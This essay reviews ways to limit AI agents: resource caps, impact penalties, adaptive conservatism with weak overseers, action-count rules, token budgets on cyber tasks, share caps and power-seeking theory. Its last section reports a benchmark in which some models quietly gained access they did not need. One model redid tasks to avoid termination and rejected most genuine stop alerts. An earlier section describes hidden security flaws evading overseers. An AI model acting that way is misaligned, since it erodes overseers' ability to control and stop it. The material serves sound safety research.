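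Krakovna and colleagues prefer a penalty because it adapts to the task. A robot that must never do anything irreversible can't make an omelette, because it would have to break eggs. With a penalty of the right size, the robot breaks the eggs, because the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty, but still walks around a vase to avoid breaking it.

Under some conditions, a limit and a price lead to the same choice. Suppose the first chip is worth 40 dollars a day to an agent and each further chip is worth 20 cents less than the one before. If chips are free, the agent uses 200. A cap of 100 holds it to 100. A price of 20 dollars a day per chip has the same effect, because the hundredth chip is worth 20.20 dollars to the agent and the next is worth only 20, so the agent gains nothing by adding it. Mathematicians call this price the Lagrange multiplier of the limit, and Lindner and colleagues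 note that a designer can interpret the strength of an impact penalty in the same way.

The match depends on knowing what the chips are worth to the agent. If that changes, the cap and the price have different effects:

| Value of the first chip | Chips used under a cap of 100 | Chips used at a price of 20 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 10 dollars | 50 | 0 |
| 30 dollars | 100 | 50 |
| 40 dollars | 100 | 100 |
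| 60 dollars | 100 | 200 |

Additional chips must also become less valuable as the agent uses more of them. If every chip is worth 30 dollars, the agent takes all it can get at a price of 29 dollars and none at 31. No price reliably makes it stop at 100 chips. A small reduction in μ can therefore take the agent from using no chips to using all it can get, which is one way the jump that Armstrong and Levinstein fear could occur.

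A cap is the better choice when harm begins once the agent uses more than a certain amount, because the cap limits how much the agent can take even if we misjudge its motives. A penalty is better when the main aim is to leave scarce chips for whoever values them most and an occasional surge in use does little damage.

### Copper and the loading berth

Suppose an agent buys copper for a cable maker at a port where traders sell 10,000 tonnes a day. One plan is to buy 400 tonnes, which is 4% of the day's volume. Another is to buy nothing and pay a small fee for exclusive use of the port's only loading berth. The agent could then ship copper it already owns, but nobody else could load a ship.

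A 5% cap on volume allows both plans. Leasing the berth even looks more modest under the cap alone, because it uses none of the day's copper.

Now suppose the designer penalises changes in what other people can achieve. The table lists invented probabilities that each of three people will reach their goals that day.

| Goal | Agent does nothing | Agent buys 400 tonnes | Agent leases the berth |
|---|---|---|---|
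| A rival ships 500 tonnes of copper | 90% | 88% | 0% |
| A farmers' cooperative loads a grain ship | 90% | 90% | 0% |
| A local foundry collects 50 tonnes by road | 90% | 88% | 90% |
| Average change | – | 1.3 points | 60 points |

If buying is worth 1 to the agent and leasing the berth is worth 1.2, the agent leases when there is no penalty. With a penalty of λ times the average change, it switches to buying once λ exceeds about 0.34. At λ = 1, buying scores 0.99 and leasing 0.6.

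The result depends on which goals the designer included. If the designer listed only the foundry, buying copper would incur a small penalty and leasing the berth none, so the penalty would push the agent towards the more harmful plan. Standard attainable utility preservation might also miss the harm, because it measures what the agent can achieve, and the agent can still load its own ships. Amodei and colleagues argued that harm to other people's interests is what ultimately matters, but thought practical systems were still far from modelling those interests well enough.

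An operator who had thought of the berth could have capped the hours that one company may reserve. A cap therefore depends on choosing the right resources, just as the penalty depends on choosing the right goals. But one goal can cover many resources. A penalty based on the rival's goal of shipping 500 tonnes would also apply to an agent that hired every crane or blocked the access road, whereas cranes and road access would each need a separate cap. The drawback of the penalty is that somebody has to estimate the percentages in the table, while a cap on volume requires only a record of sales.

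Like a per-actor cap, an impact penalty deals poorly with many unconnected agents acting at once. If 25 of them each buy 4% of the copper, none is left, although each appears to do little harm. Armstrong and Levinstein recognise this problem and suggest making each AI indifferent to the others' existence, but they call this a patch.

### Letting the strength adjust itself

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) made progress on choosing the strength of a penalty. It adapts attainable utility preservation for agents built on language models. It replaces the auxiliary goals with overseers, which can be weaker models or any other program that scores each proposed action.

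At each step, the main agent proposes several actions, including a cautious one such as doing nothing. The penalty for action a is

Δ(s, a) = Σ|q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a₀)|,

where q_i is the score from overseer i and a₀ is the cautious action. The system chooses the action with the highest value of U(s, a) − λΔ(s, a), where U is the main agent's own rating. Afterwards it learns whether the action did harm and adjusts λ:

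new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α).

The loss is 1 for a harmful action and 0 for a harmless one, α is the rate of harm the operator will accept, and η sets how quickly λ changes. With α at 5% and η at 0.3, each harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions cancel out one harmful one, so λ stays level only if one action in twenty does harm.

In effect, the system changes the price until it meets a limit on the rate of harm. Overman and Bayati prove that after n actions the average loss is at most

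α + ((λ_safe − λ₀)/η + 1)/n,

where λ₀ is the starting strength and λ_safe is a strength at which the system always chooses the cautious action. If λ_safe is 3 and λ₀ is 0, the bound with the same settings is 8.7% after 300 actions and 5.4% after 3,000. It holds even if an adversary chooses the situations, provided that the cautious action is always harmless and that the overseers' scores distinguish every other action from it.

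They tested the method on 300 real software problems from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. For each problem, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three fixes with different amounts of effort. In about half the cases, the researchers secretly told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough fix. The least thorough fix was always honest and served as the cautious option. Ten overseers running a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each fix after seeing it and four random files from the project.

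The last column below, which is not from the paper, gives the success rate expected from choosing at random between the most and least thorough fixes, in proportions that produce the same rate of flaws.

| Choice of fix | Fixes with a hidden flaw | Problems solved | Solved by random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the least thorough | 0% | 12.0% | – |
| Target of 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
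| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% | – |

The rate of flaws stayed close to the target or below it, as the theory predicts. But the overseers added little. At the 5% target, the system solved 0.8 percentage points more of the problems than random choice would have, or about two out of 300. The method can control how often harm occurs even when the overseers are poor at recognising it, by falling back on the cautious option more often.

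The second test used text adventure games in which players can gain by lying, stealing or hurting others. In one game, the share of ethical violations fell from 21.5% without a penalty to 12.7% with a target of 15%, and the average reward hardly changed (54.0 against 55.5). With a target of 5%, violations fell to 6.2%, but the reward dropped to 39.5. The test used the same violation counts to identify the cautious action and to determine the loss, an advantage few real systems would have.

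The need to observe harm is the main obstacle to using this method outside a test. In the software test, the researchers knew which fixes contained flaws because they had requested the flaws. A company might not discover such a flaw for months, or ever. Overman and Bayati show that random errors and limited delays in reporting losses weaken the guarantee only moderately, but acknowledge that many real systems would rarely receive reliable reports. They also say the method is poorly suited to rare catastrophes. A 1% rate of harm might be tolerable for small coding errors, but not for deleting a company's database.

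### Counting actions instead

An operator could limit something easier to observe and count than harm. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take in a row without human supervision. He argues that impact measures work only where somebody can observe the state of the world, which is impossible for an agent on the open internet. Actions are easier to track because designers decide which ones an agent can take, and the agent can record each one.

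The simplest version of the rule lets an agent take T actions if experience shows that all sequences of up to T − 1 actions carry very low risk. The agent must then stop or consult a person. Developers would tell a regulator which actions the agent can take, how long it may act alone and what evidence supports that limit. They might count only actions that affect the outside world, such as calls to other software, rather than every word the agent generates.

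Osogami also explains why he would not rely on limits to computing power. Better methods can produce the same ability with less computation, an agent can store the results of one run for use in another, and several copies can search for a solution in parallel. These objections also apply to a cap on an agent's share of a cluster. Counting actions avoids the first two, because a plan can affect things only through actions, however little computation it took.

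Several agents working together would need a combined count. Osogami suggests recording their actions as a connected graph and limiting its size, but he has no solution for agents that happen to work together without communicating.

The step from T − 1 to T is also less cautious than it looks. An agent with ten possible actions has 100,000 sequences of five actions and a million of six. Safety tests can cover only a tiny fraction of the longer sequences, and an agent that plans well may find a rare harmful one. Osogami accepts that length is not a direct measure of risk and offers the rule as a starting point.

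Overman and Bayati's method also works without a full model of the world, since its overseers score proposed actions directly. However, it needs a report of harm after the agent acts, while Osogami's method needs only a count of actions. Counting can't show when a short sequence is harmful, so Osogami would keep dangerous actions out of the agent's reach from the start. That works for launching a missile, which is dangerous in almost any situation. It works less well for leasing a loading berth, which is usually harmless but could let the copper buyer shut its rivals out of the port in a single action.

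## How much more can an agent do under the same cap as models improve?

Osogami points out that better methods can produce the same ability with less computation, which is a problem for any cap on computing power. A cap that restrains an agent this year may hardly restrain the model that replaces it next year. How serious this is depends on how much a cap on computation limits agents today and how quickly that effect weakens.

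### What a small budget prevents

In *More compute, more capability* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents the same security tasks with different token budgets. Its main measure is the time horizon, the length of task, measured in hours of a skilled human's time, that an agent can complete with an 80% success rate. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lifted the horizon of the most advanced models from about 2 hours to about 14. An operator who cut the budget back to 2.5 million would shorten the horizon to about a seventh.

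AISI also uses a longer exercise called "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model AISI tested finished it on a budget under 30 million tokens. These budgets are absolute caps, but a share cap also limits an agent to some amount of computation at any given moment, so the results apply to it too.

A fixed budget cuts off long tasks first because they need more tokens. For 211 software tasks and 78 security tasks, AISI compared the time a skilled human needs with the fewest tokens any agent had used to succeed. Token use grew in proportion to human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, an hour-long task took millions, and a week-long task took billions. Suppose an hour-long task takes 2 million tokens and the power is 1. A budget of 2.5 million would cover it, but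 an eight-hour task would need 16 million, so the agent would run out less than a sixth of the way through.

A budget 20 times as large lengthened the horizon sevenfold. If tokens were the only obstacle, the horizon should have grown at least 20-fold, so agents probably failed some long tasks for other reasons.

Small cuts to a large budget make little difference. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), a study by AISI with the security company Irregular, found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and might solve 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of 25 points over 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling, so halving the 50 million budget would lower the success rate by only about 5 points. An operator would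 have to halve the budget several times to take away most of the model's ability.

Spending caps are rarely that tight. Runs limited to 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average, and always less than $60. A cap of $100 a day would stop most runaway bills, but an agent could still make about ten such runs every day.

In some kinds of work, extra tokens hardly help. On HealthBench, which tests how well models answer health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that more computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code it wrote. A token cap would therefore do little to limit an agent that gives medical advice, however harmful its mistakes might be.

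Even in security tasks, raising an agent's budget eventually increases the cost per success, which AISI and Irregular calculated by dividing the cost of all attempts by the number that succeed. This cost falls at first because more attempts succeed, then rises because the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake. A company that wants value for money would set its cap near the budget with the lowest cost per success. But the agent can already do much of what it is capable of at that budget, so a cap set to control costs shouldn't be relied on to limit ability.

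### The same budget with newer models

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports results for seven models on The Last Ones, a 32-step scenario that it estimates would take a human 14 hours instead of 20. With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8.

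Raising the budget tenfold, to 100 million tokens, improved results by at most 59%, which would be about 6 more steps for Opus 4.6. Model improvements over eighteen months had added 8 steps without any increase in tokens.

Later models went much further. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole exercise in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens in these exercises, so the results can't be compared directly with the 9.8 steps.

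AISI's collection of shorter security tasks allows a fairer comparison, because every model had the same limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, under that limit, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The collection includes six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and it also solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit.

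An agent can also improve while its model keeps the same name. The Mythos Preview that completed the exercise was a newer version than the one AISI first tested under that name. An operator who reviews a cap only when an agent moves to a new model could miss such an improvement. However, AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the collection.

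### How much time does a cap buy?

If an operator keeps the same cap while models improve, the agent eventually reaches the ability that the cap originally took away. If the cap divides the time horizon by h, and the horizon of capped agents doubles every D months, the delay is

delay = D × log₂(h).

To make up for a sevenfold cut, the horizon has to double about 2.8 times (log₂ 7). In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon on its security tasks was doubling every 4.7 months, which gives a delay of 13 months. An agent with 2.5 million tokens could then do what an agent with 50 million could do 13 months earlier. The delay depends heavily on the doubling time.

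| Doubling time | Basis | Delay from a sevenfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | AISI's estimate of November 2025 | 22 months |
| 4.7 months | AISI's estimate of February 2026 | 13 months |
| 4 months | METR's software tasks, including Mythos Preview | 11 months |
| 2.9 months | A trend 60% steeper than AISI's February estimate | 8 months |

AISI calculated the doubling time from the results of METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons in software engineering. The last row uses AISI's July finding that, for models of the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper when agents had 50 million tokens than when they had 2.5 million. This row only illustrates a faster rate, because the delay depends on how fast agents improve under the smaller budget. But Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat the 4.7-month trend under the smaller budget, and AISI did not know in May whether they marked a new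 trend.

The real delay may be shorter still. A model that solves every task of eight hours or more with 2.5 million tokens should have a horizon well above the 2 hours AISI reported for that budget in July. The July figure is approximate, and the May result depends on only six tasks. But if capped agents can already handle tasks of eight to twelve hours, most of the delay has already passed.

Because the trend is steeper at 50 million tokens, a capped agent would fall further behind an uncapped one even as it became able to do longer tasks. Suppose their horizons start at 2 and 14 hours and double every 4.7 and 2.9 months, respectively. A year later, the capped agent could do tasks of about 12 hours, almost as long as the uncapped agent could do at the start. The uncapped agent's horizon would be about 240 hours, so the capped agent's would have fallen from a seventh of it to a twentieth.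 These figures are only a rough guide because they extend the trends far beyond 12 hours, the length of AISI's longest task.

All these delays depend on the operator moving the agent to each new model, on progress continuing at the same pace, and on other kinds of work resembling security tasks. An agent that keeps its old model under the same cap gains nothing from the trend. The human times are uncertain too, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Leaving out any single model would put the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months and the delay between 11.5 and 14 months.

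The period a cap covers matters even more. AISI's budgets covered a whole task, whereas many operators set limits per day or per month. If an agent may use 2.5 million tokens a day and can save its notes overnight, it can use 50 million on one task in 20 days. The cap then delays the work by less than three weeks instead of a year. AISI's agents similarly needed a tool that condensed their earlier work so that they could continue on long runs. Someone could also split the 50 million tokens across 20 accounts, but that would help less if each step of the task depends on the one before.

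### What happens when the pool grows too

Under a share cap, the agent benefits from growth in the pool as well as from better models. Its usable capability grows in proportion to

c × R(t) × e(t),

where c is the cap, R(t) is the pool at time t, and e(t) is how much work of a given standard one unit of the pool can do. If the 10,000-chip cluster triples in size and each chip does ten times as much work, an agent with a 1% cap goes from 100 chips to the equivalent of 3,000. Its capability has grown 30-fold without any change to c.

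Prices give a rough idea of how fast e is growing. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question. The number of answers that 100 dollars could buy rose from about 330 to about 250,000.

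How fast the cost falls depends on the kind of work and on how new the ability is. Roodman and Bye found drops of 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. The cost of matching a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. Even within mathematics, research that *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites found that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one test and 3.23-fold on another.

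These costs are in dollars, so they also include the falling price of hardware. According to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Dividing 13 by 1.3 leaves a tenfold annual gain in what a given amount of computing power can do. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because part of the fall in prices comes from lower profit margins, which don't increase what a chip can do.

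The pool has also grown quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. In November 2026, its *Data Insights* put growth over the latest year at 2.6-fold. Growth may continue at about that pace, since the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Growth shows signs of slowing further, but Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief* that these signs are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

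Suppose three agents start with the same computing power. The first has a cap on computing power equal to 100 of today's chips, the second has a cap on spending, and the third has a cap on its share of the world's AI computing capacity. If that capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, the agents' computing power soon differs widely. The table shows how much more work of a fixed standard each could do.

| Type of cap | Growth in one year | Growth in two years | Growth in two years if costs fall only 4.7-fold a year |
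|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed computing power | 10-fold | 100-fold | 13-fold |
| Fixed dollars | 13-fold | 169-fold | 22-fold |
| Fixed share | 26-fold | 676-fold | 88-fold |

The share cap loosens fastest because the agent gets more computing power every year and can do more with each unit of it. But a share cap loosens faster than a spending cap only when the pool grows by more than 30% a year, because a dollar buys 30% more computing power each year. If a hospital ran agents on a cluster it never expanded, its spending cap would loosen faster than its share cap. At the other extreme, Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If our 10,000-chip cluster grew that fast, 1% of it would rise from 100 chips to nearly 1,100 in two years.

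The operator has to measure R and e in the same unit. Computing power usually means how many arithmetic operations a chip can do per second, but running an agent also depends on other features of the chip, such as how fast it can read its memory. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* accounts for these features and finds that the world's capacity for running agents grew almost twice as much as its raw computing power. If R grows 4.6-fold instead of 2.6-fold, the annual gain in e has to fall from 10-fold to about 5.7-fold, because R now includes some of the improvement previously counted in e. The product is 26 either way. Multiplying 4.6 by 10 would count that improvement twice.

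An agent that can do 676 times as much work of a fixed standard is not 676 times as able. If success rises by the same number of points with each doubling of computation, as in AISI's tests, a 676-fold increase adds that number of points a little over nine times. But the table counts only work that today's models can already do, and newer models can complete tasks at which older ones fail on any budget AISI has tried.

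If current trends continue, Epoch AI expects a shortage of computing power to make the most advanced models more expensive to use, while smaller, cheaper models catch up with today's best. By May 2026, the hourly price of renting a chip had risen about 30% since the start of the year. A fixed-dollar cap could therefore become tighter for an agent that always uses the newest model, even as it loosens for work that older models can do.

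A small percentage can still be a lot of computing power. According to *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), the chips made over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models. An actor with 1% of those chips could run between a few hundred thousand and a few million agents.

### Does a constant share keep relative power constant?

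Someone who favours share caps could accept all of these figures and reply that they don't matter, because rivals and defenders improve as well. If the whole pool becomes 676 times as productive, an agent with 1% of it is no stronger compared with everyone else. In symbols, the agent's work divided by the work of all the others is

(c/(1 − c)) × (e_agent/e_others).

If the agent and the others get the same work out of each chip, an agent with 1% of the pool always does one ninety-ninth as much as the rest combined, whatever the pool's size. An absolute cap would make it fall behind. At the growth rates in the table, an agent that starts with 1% of the pool would have only 0.25% after two years under a fixed-dollar cap, and 0.15% under a fixed cap on computing power.

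A constant share also restricts an actor that would otherwise outgrow everyone else. In an illustration from Epoch AI, the two leading AI companies together hold 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadruple it every year, while the world's total only triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. A joint cap of 20% would still let them triple their computing power every year, along with the world's total, but it would prevent them from shrinking everyone else's share.

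The reply is right only if everyone gets the improvements at about the same time. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), from June, reports a lag of about four months in general ability, and Epoch AI's figures from October show a lag of six to seven months in security work. Suppose an agent runs the best closed model while everyone else runs models six and a half months behind, and that this lag applies to efficiency too. If efficiency improves tenfold per year, the agent gets about 3.5 times as much work out of each chip as everyone else. With 1% of the chips, it does about 3.4% of all the work.

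If the lag stays the same length, the agent's relative power stays constant, but it is greater than the agent's share of the pool. If the lag grows, so does the agent's relative power. In the extreme case, where everyone else keeps today's software for two years, each of the agent's chips would end up doing 100 times as much work as anyone else's. An agent with 1% of the pool could then do as much as all the others combined.

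For a share cap to work, the harm must also depend on the agent's power relative to everyone else's. In a market, it largely does. Under the square-root law, a trader who buys 1% of the day's volume moves the price by the same percentage in a large market as in a small one, if both are equally volatile. But if a harmful task takes 50 million tokens, an agent that has them can complete it even if everyone else combined has 99 times as many. The others' tokens help only if they use them to prevent that harm, and some kinds of harm need hardly any of the capped resource.

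In computer security, attackers and defenders both benefit. AISI reports that defenders have made significant advances in finding weaknesses with recent models. But finding a weakness doesn't protect users until they have the fix. Bogaart and colleagues point out that developers often publish a fix before it has reached users, who remain exposed in the meantime. More computing power can help a developer write the fix sooner, but it does less to get the fix onto millions of phones and routers.

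Polls that Epoch AI ran with Ipsos in June and September 2026 found no detectable rise in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident. We would expect this result if defenders were keeping up with attackers, but three months is a short time, and a poll could easily miss a small increase. Adults' answers about their own lives are also weak evidence about attacks on companies.

People who supervise agents don't become 26 times as productive each year. Suppose an agent produces 100 reports a day and one person reads them all. If the agent has a share cap and uses all its extra capacity to write more reports, it will produce 2,600 a day after a year and 67,600 after two. A reviewer who still reads 100 a day will then see only one in 676. The agent will be no more powerful relative to the other programs on the cluster, but almost none of its work will be reviewed. The operator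 could keep lowering the cap, or give other AI agents part of the same pool to review the reports. The reviewing agents' capacity would grow along with the first agent's output, but they would have to recognise harmful work far better than the overseers in Overman and Bayati's software test did.

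## Which kinds of power need little of the capped resource?

Holding an agent to 1% of the chips limits its power only if influence depends on resources. The best argument that it does is the strategy-stealing assumption, named by Christiano (2019). Under this assumption, if an AI with the wrong goals could do something to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could do something equivalent and gain about as much influence.

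### Why others can copy a good strategy

Imagine 100 parties that each own 1% of the world's computing power. One is an AI that has found a way to turn its 1% into 5%. The other 99 can try the same method, but not all 100 can succeed, because their shares would add up to 500%. On average, each party ends up with 1%. By this reasoning, an agent capped at 1% can expect about 1% of the influence, however clever its plan.

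Jessica Taylor proves a version of this in *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In these games, the players divide a fixed total under rules that treat them all alike, and the result may depend on facts that nobody knows. Suppose one of 100 players is the agent and the other 99 copy its strategy, each making any random choices independently. All 100 then play the same way, so each can expect 1% of the total, and the 99 together can expect 99%. This holds whatever the unknown facts are, and the 99 don't need to coordinate.

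The theorem protects only majorities. In another of Taylor's games, each player picks an option, and the players who picked the most popular one share the prize. If there are 100 options, a group with 51% of the players can secretly agree on one at random. Each other player has a 1% chance of matching it, so the group can expect at least 99% of the prize. Fifty-one agents with 1% of the players each could do this together, though none of them could do it alone.

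A reply to Taylor's post shows that even a majority can lose. Suppose five people have 10 dollars each, and each chooses red or blue. Everyone in the larger group then pays a dollar to each person in the smaller group. Two friends who choose different colours start with 20 dollars between them and finish with 21 or 23, whatever the other three do.

### When copying fails

Christiano meant the assumption as a premise for other arguments, not as an established result, and he accepts that it has exceptions. For example, people who care less about the distant future than an AI does will put less effort into shaping it, which he thinks may give the AI a one-time advantage. People may also give their resources to an AI because doing so seems like a good idea at the time. Wei Dai replied that even a one-time advantage could deprive humanity of much of the future's value, and that people can't copy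 a strategy too subtle for them to understand.

*Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* (Carlsmith, 2025) gives more exceptions. Some competitors will lie and steal while others refuse to. People have fragile bodies to protect, and AIs don't. It may also be easier to persuade people of some values than others. Carlsmith worries most about agents that want only to grow and consume, because they can burn resources to expand faster, while agents that want those resources for something else have a reason to hold back.

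Taylor notes that the best way to gain resources can depend on where a party is, so others can't simply copy its actions. The total amount of resources may also not be fixed, so an agent with 1% of a cluster might win concessions by threatening to erase the shared storage. Users who need that storage can't credibly make the same threat.

Defending against an agent may take more resources than attacking. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that well-behaved AI systems would often fail to stop dangerous ones, partly because attack is easier than defence and partly because people would not trust the good systems enough. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* adds that a defensive AI would have to obey the law, because the people controlling it would be liable for what it did.

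*An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* gives reasons to expect more balance, since attackers and defenders need to understand the same systems and search for the same weaknesses. But they don't need the same success rate, because an attacker may need only one weakness. If a defender has a 99% chance of finding each of 100 weaknesses, and the chances are independent, it has a 63% chance of missing at least one.

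### One per cent of the votes or the money

Voting is the simplest example of how share and power can differ. Suppose three parties hold 50, 49 and 1 of the 100 votes, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. The Banzhaf index measures each party's power by counting the winning groups that would lose without it.

| Winning group | Votes | Parties the group needs |
|---|---|---|
| Holders of 50 and 49 | 99 | Both |
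| Holders of 50 and 1 | 51 | Both |
| All three | 100 | Only the holder of 50 |

The holder of 50 votes appears three times in the last column and the other two appear once each, five in all, so their power is 60%, 20% and 20%. The party with 1 vote has as much power as the party with 49, because either can give the largest party the majority it needs.

If one vote moved from the second party to the first, the first would have 51 and could decide everything alone. The smallest party would still have 1% of the votes but no power. To detect this kind of power, an operator would have to calculate the index from the voting rule and everyone's votes, and recalculate it whenever either changes. The index treats every combination of parties as equally likely, so it can mislead when some parties always vote together.

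Borrowing can also make a small share count for more. In many markets, a trader has to deposit only a fraction of a position's value, called the margin. With a 5% margin, 1 million dollars controls a position worth 20 million. Suppose all traders in a market have 100 million dollars between them, and an agent has 1% of it. If the agent borrows as much as it can and the others borrow nothing, positions total 119 million dollars and the agent holds almost 17% of them. If everyone borrows to the limit, the agent holds only 1% of positions.

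Suppose an agent holds a 20-million-dollar position on a 1-million-dollar deposit. A 5% price move against it would wipe out the deposit, and its broker might then close the whole position at once. The operator couldn't tell from a cap on the agent's own money how large that trade could be. The operator should cap the full value of the agent's positions, much as futures regulators count contracts rather than deposits.

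### Power as a range of options

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* offers a definition that covers votes, money and everything else an agent might use. It measures power by how well an agent could do, on average, across many possible goals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of (V(s) − R(s)).

Here s is the agent's current situation. Each goal assigns a reward to every situation, and R(s) is the reward for the current one. V(s) is the most reward the agent could collect from now on if it pursued that goal. γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't change where it already is. The factor in front puts the result on the same scale as a single reward.

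Suppose each situation is worth a random amount between 0 and 1. An agent that can never leave its current situation has a power of 1/2, because the average situation is worth 1/2. An agent that can choose between two situations, and stay in the better one, has a power of 2/3. With n situations to choose from, its power is n/(n + 1).

Resources affect the formula's result only if they let the agent reach more situations. An agent with 100 chips has a power of 0.67 if it can leave a database in only two states, while an agent with one chip and an administrator's password has a power of 0.91 if it can leave the database in any of ten states.

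Under this definition, a patient agent also loses almost no power by giving up resources that it can take back. If an agent can always move from either of two situations to the other in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, its power in the two differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 when γ is 0.99. So an agent that returns 200 chips but can reclaim them a moment later is almost as powerful as before, even though it would count as much smaller under a cap on current holdings.

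The measure depends on which goals go into the average. If the only goal were to be switched off, being switched off would give an agent the most power. The paper deals with this by comparing the options in each situation. If one situation offers a copy of every option in another, plus some extra ones, the first gives at least as much power for most ways of weighting the goals. But nobody could calculate the average for a real company's network, so an operator can't use the measure directly as a limit.

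Tarsney defines power without using an average. An agent gains power if it can still bring about every result it could before, with the same probabilities, and can now bring about others. He proves that an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to take such a gain than to refuse it. If the gain widens its options in every direction, the agent will almost certainly take it, even at a small enough risk of a bad outcome.

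The philosopher Dmitri Gallow objects that results like these can be trivial. If power means the ability to pursue your goals without giving anything up, then of course it is useful. Tarsney replies that simple results can still be informative, for instance about the risks an agent would run. But he concedes that most real choices open some options and close others, so his definition of power rarely ranks them.

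The theory gives more support to the claim that agents will seek information than to the claim that they will seek chips. Free information can't reduce an agent's options, because the agent can always ignore it. Money, energy and computing power fit the theory only if they help with every possible goal, and Tarsney calls that link more tenuous. A cap on chips therefore doesn't cover information, the resource for which the argument is strongest.

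### Permissions and credentials

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database needed one credential and one command. An operator may grant such access deliberately, or an agent may take more access than its task requires. *SysAdmin*, a benchmark published in July (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026), tests whether agents do the latter.

Each model managed an isolated Linux computer and worked through ten tasks in a row, with up to 25 turns per task. The tasks gave the model opportunities to gain power it did not need to complete them. For example, a model asked to set up secure remote login could also add its own key to the administrator's account to keep access afterwards. Adding the key takes one line of text and almost no computation.

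The researchers ran four versions of the test. In one, they told the model they would terminate it if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. In another, they warned that they would check for shortcuts. The third included both messages, and the fourth included neither. Seven models did ten runs of each version, for a total of 2,800 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as judge, flagged 51 tasks for power-seeking, and human reviewers confirmed 40 of them, or 1.4% of all tasks.

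| Model | Tasks with power-seeking, after correction |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.03% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78% |
| Grok 4 | 0.78% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.28% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.00% |

Judging by its rate, Gemini 2.5 Pro accounted for about 22 of the 40 confirmed cases. It often finished a task, then started another it had seen in the queue and invented the instructions. Azarm and colleagues attribute much of this to hallucination rather than strategy. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes returned to earlier tasks to raise its pass rate above 70% and avoid termination, and it openly stated that reason. Power-seeking was about nine times as common in tasks of 16 to 20 turns as in tasks of five or fewer.

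The true rate of unnecessary access is probably higher. The researchers told the judge not to flag needless use of administrator rights where that is standard practice, even though a limit on permissions would aim to prevent it. Reviewers also checked only a sample of the tasks that the judge had not flagged. They found no missed cases in the first 51 or in the others they checked later, and assumed the rest were harmless. Finding none in 51 tasks would, by itself, be consistent with a miss rate of up to about 6%, or about 160 tasks.

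The rates also leave out refusals to stop. In some runs, the researchers sent a security alert telling the model to abandon its task. Claude Opus 4.6 treated 60% to 70% of these alerts as attacks and rejected them, even though they contained the correct code. An operator who relies on a message to stop an agent at its cap could have the same problem, so software outside the model should enforce the limit. Newer models have since replaced all seven models.

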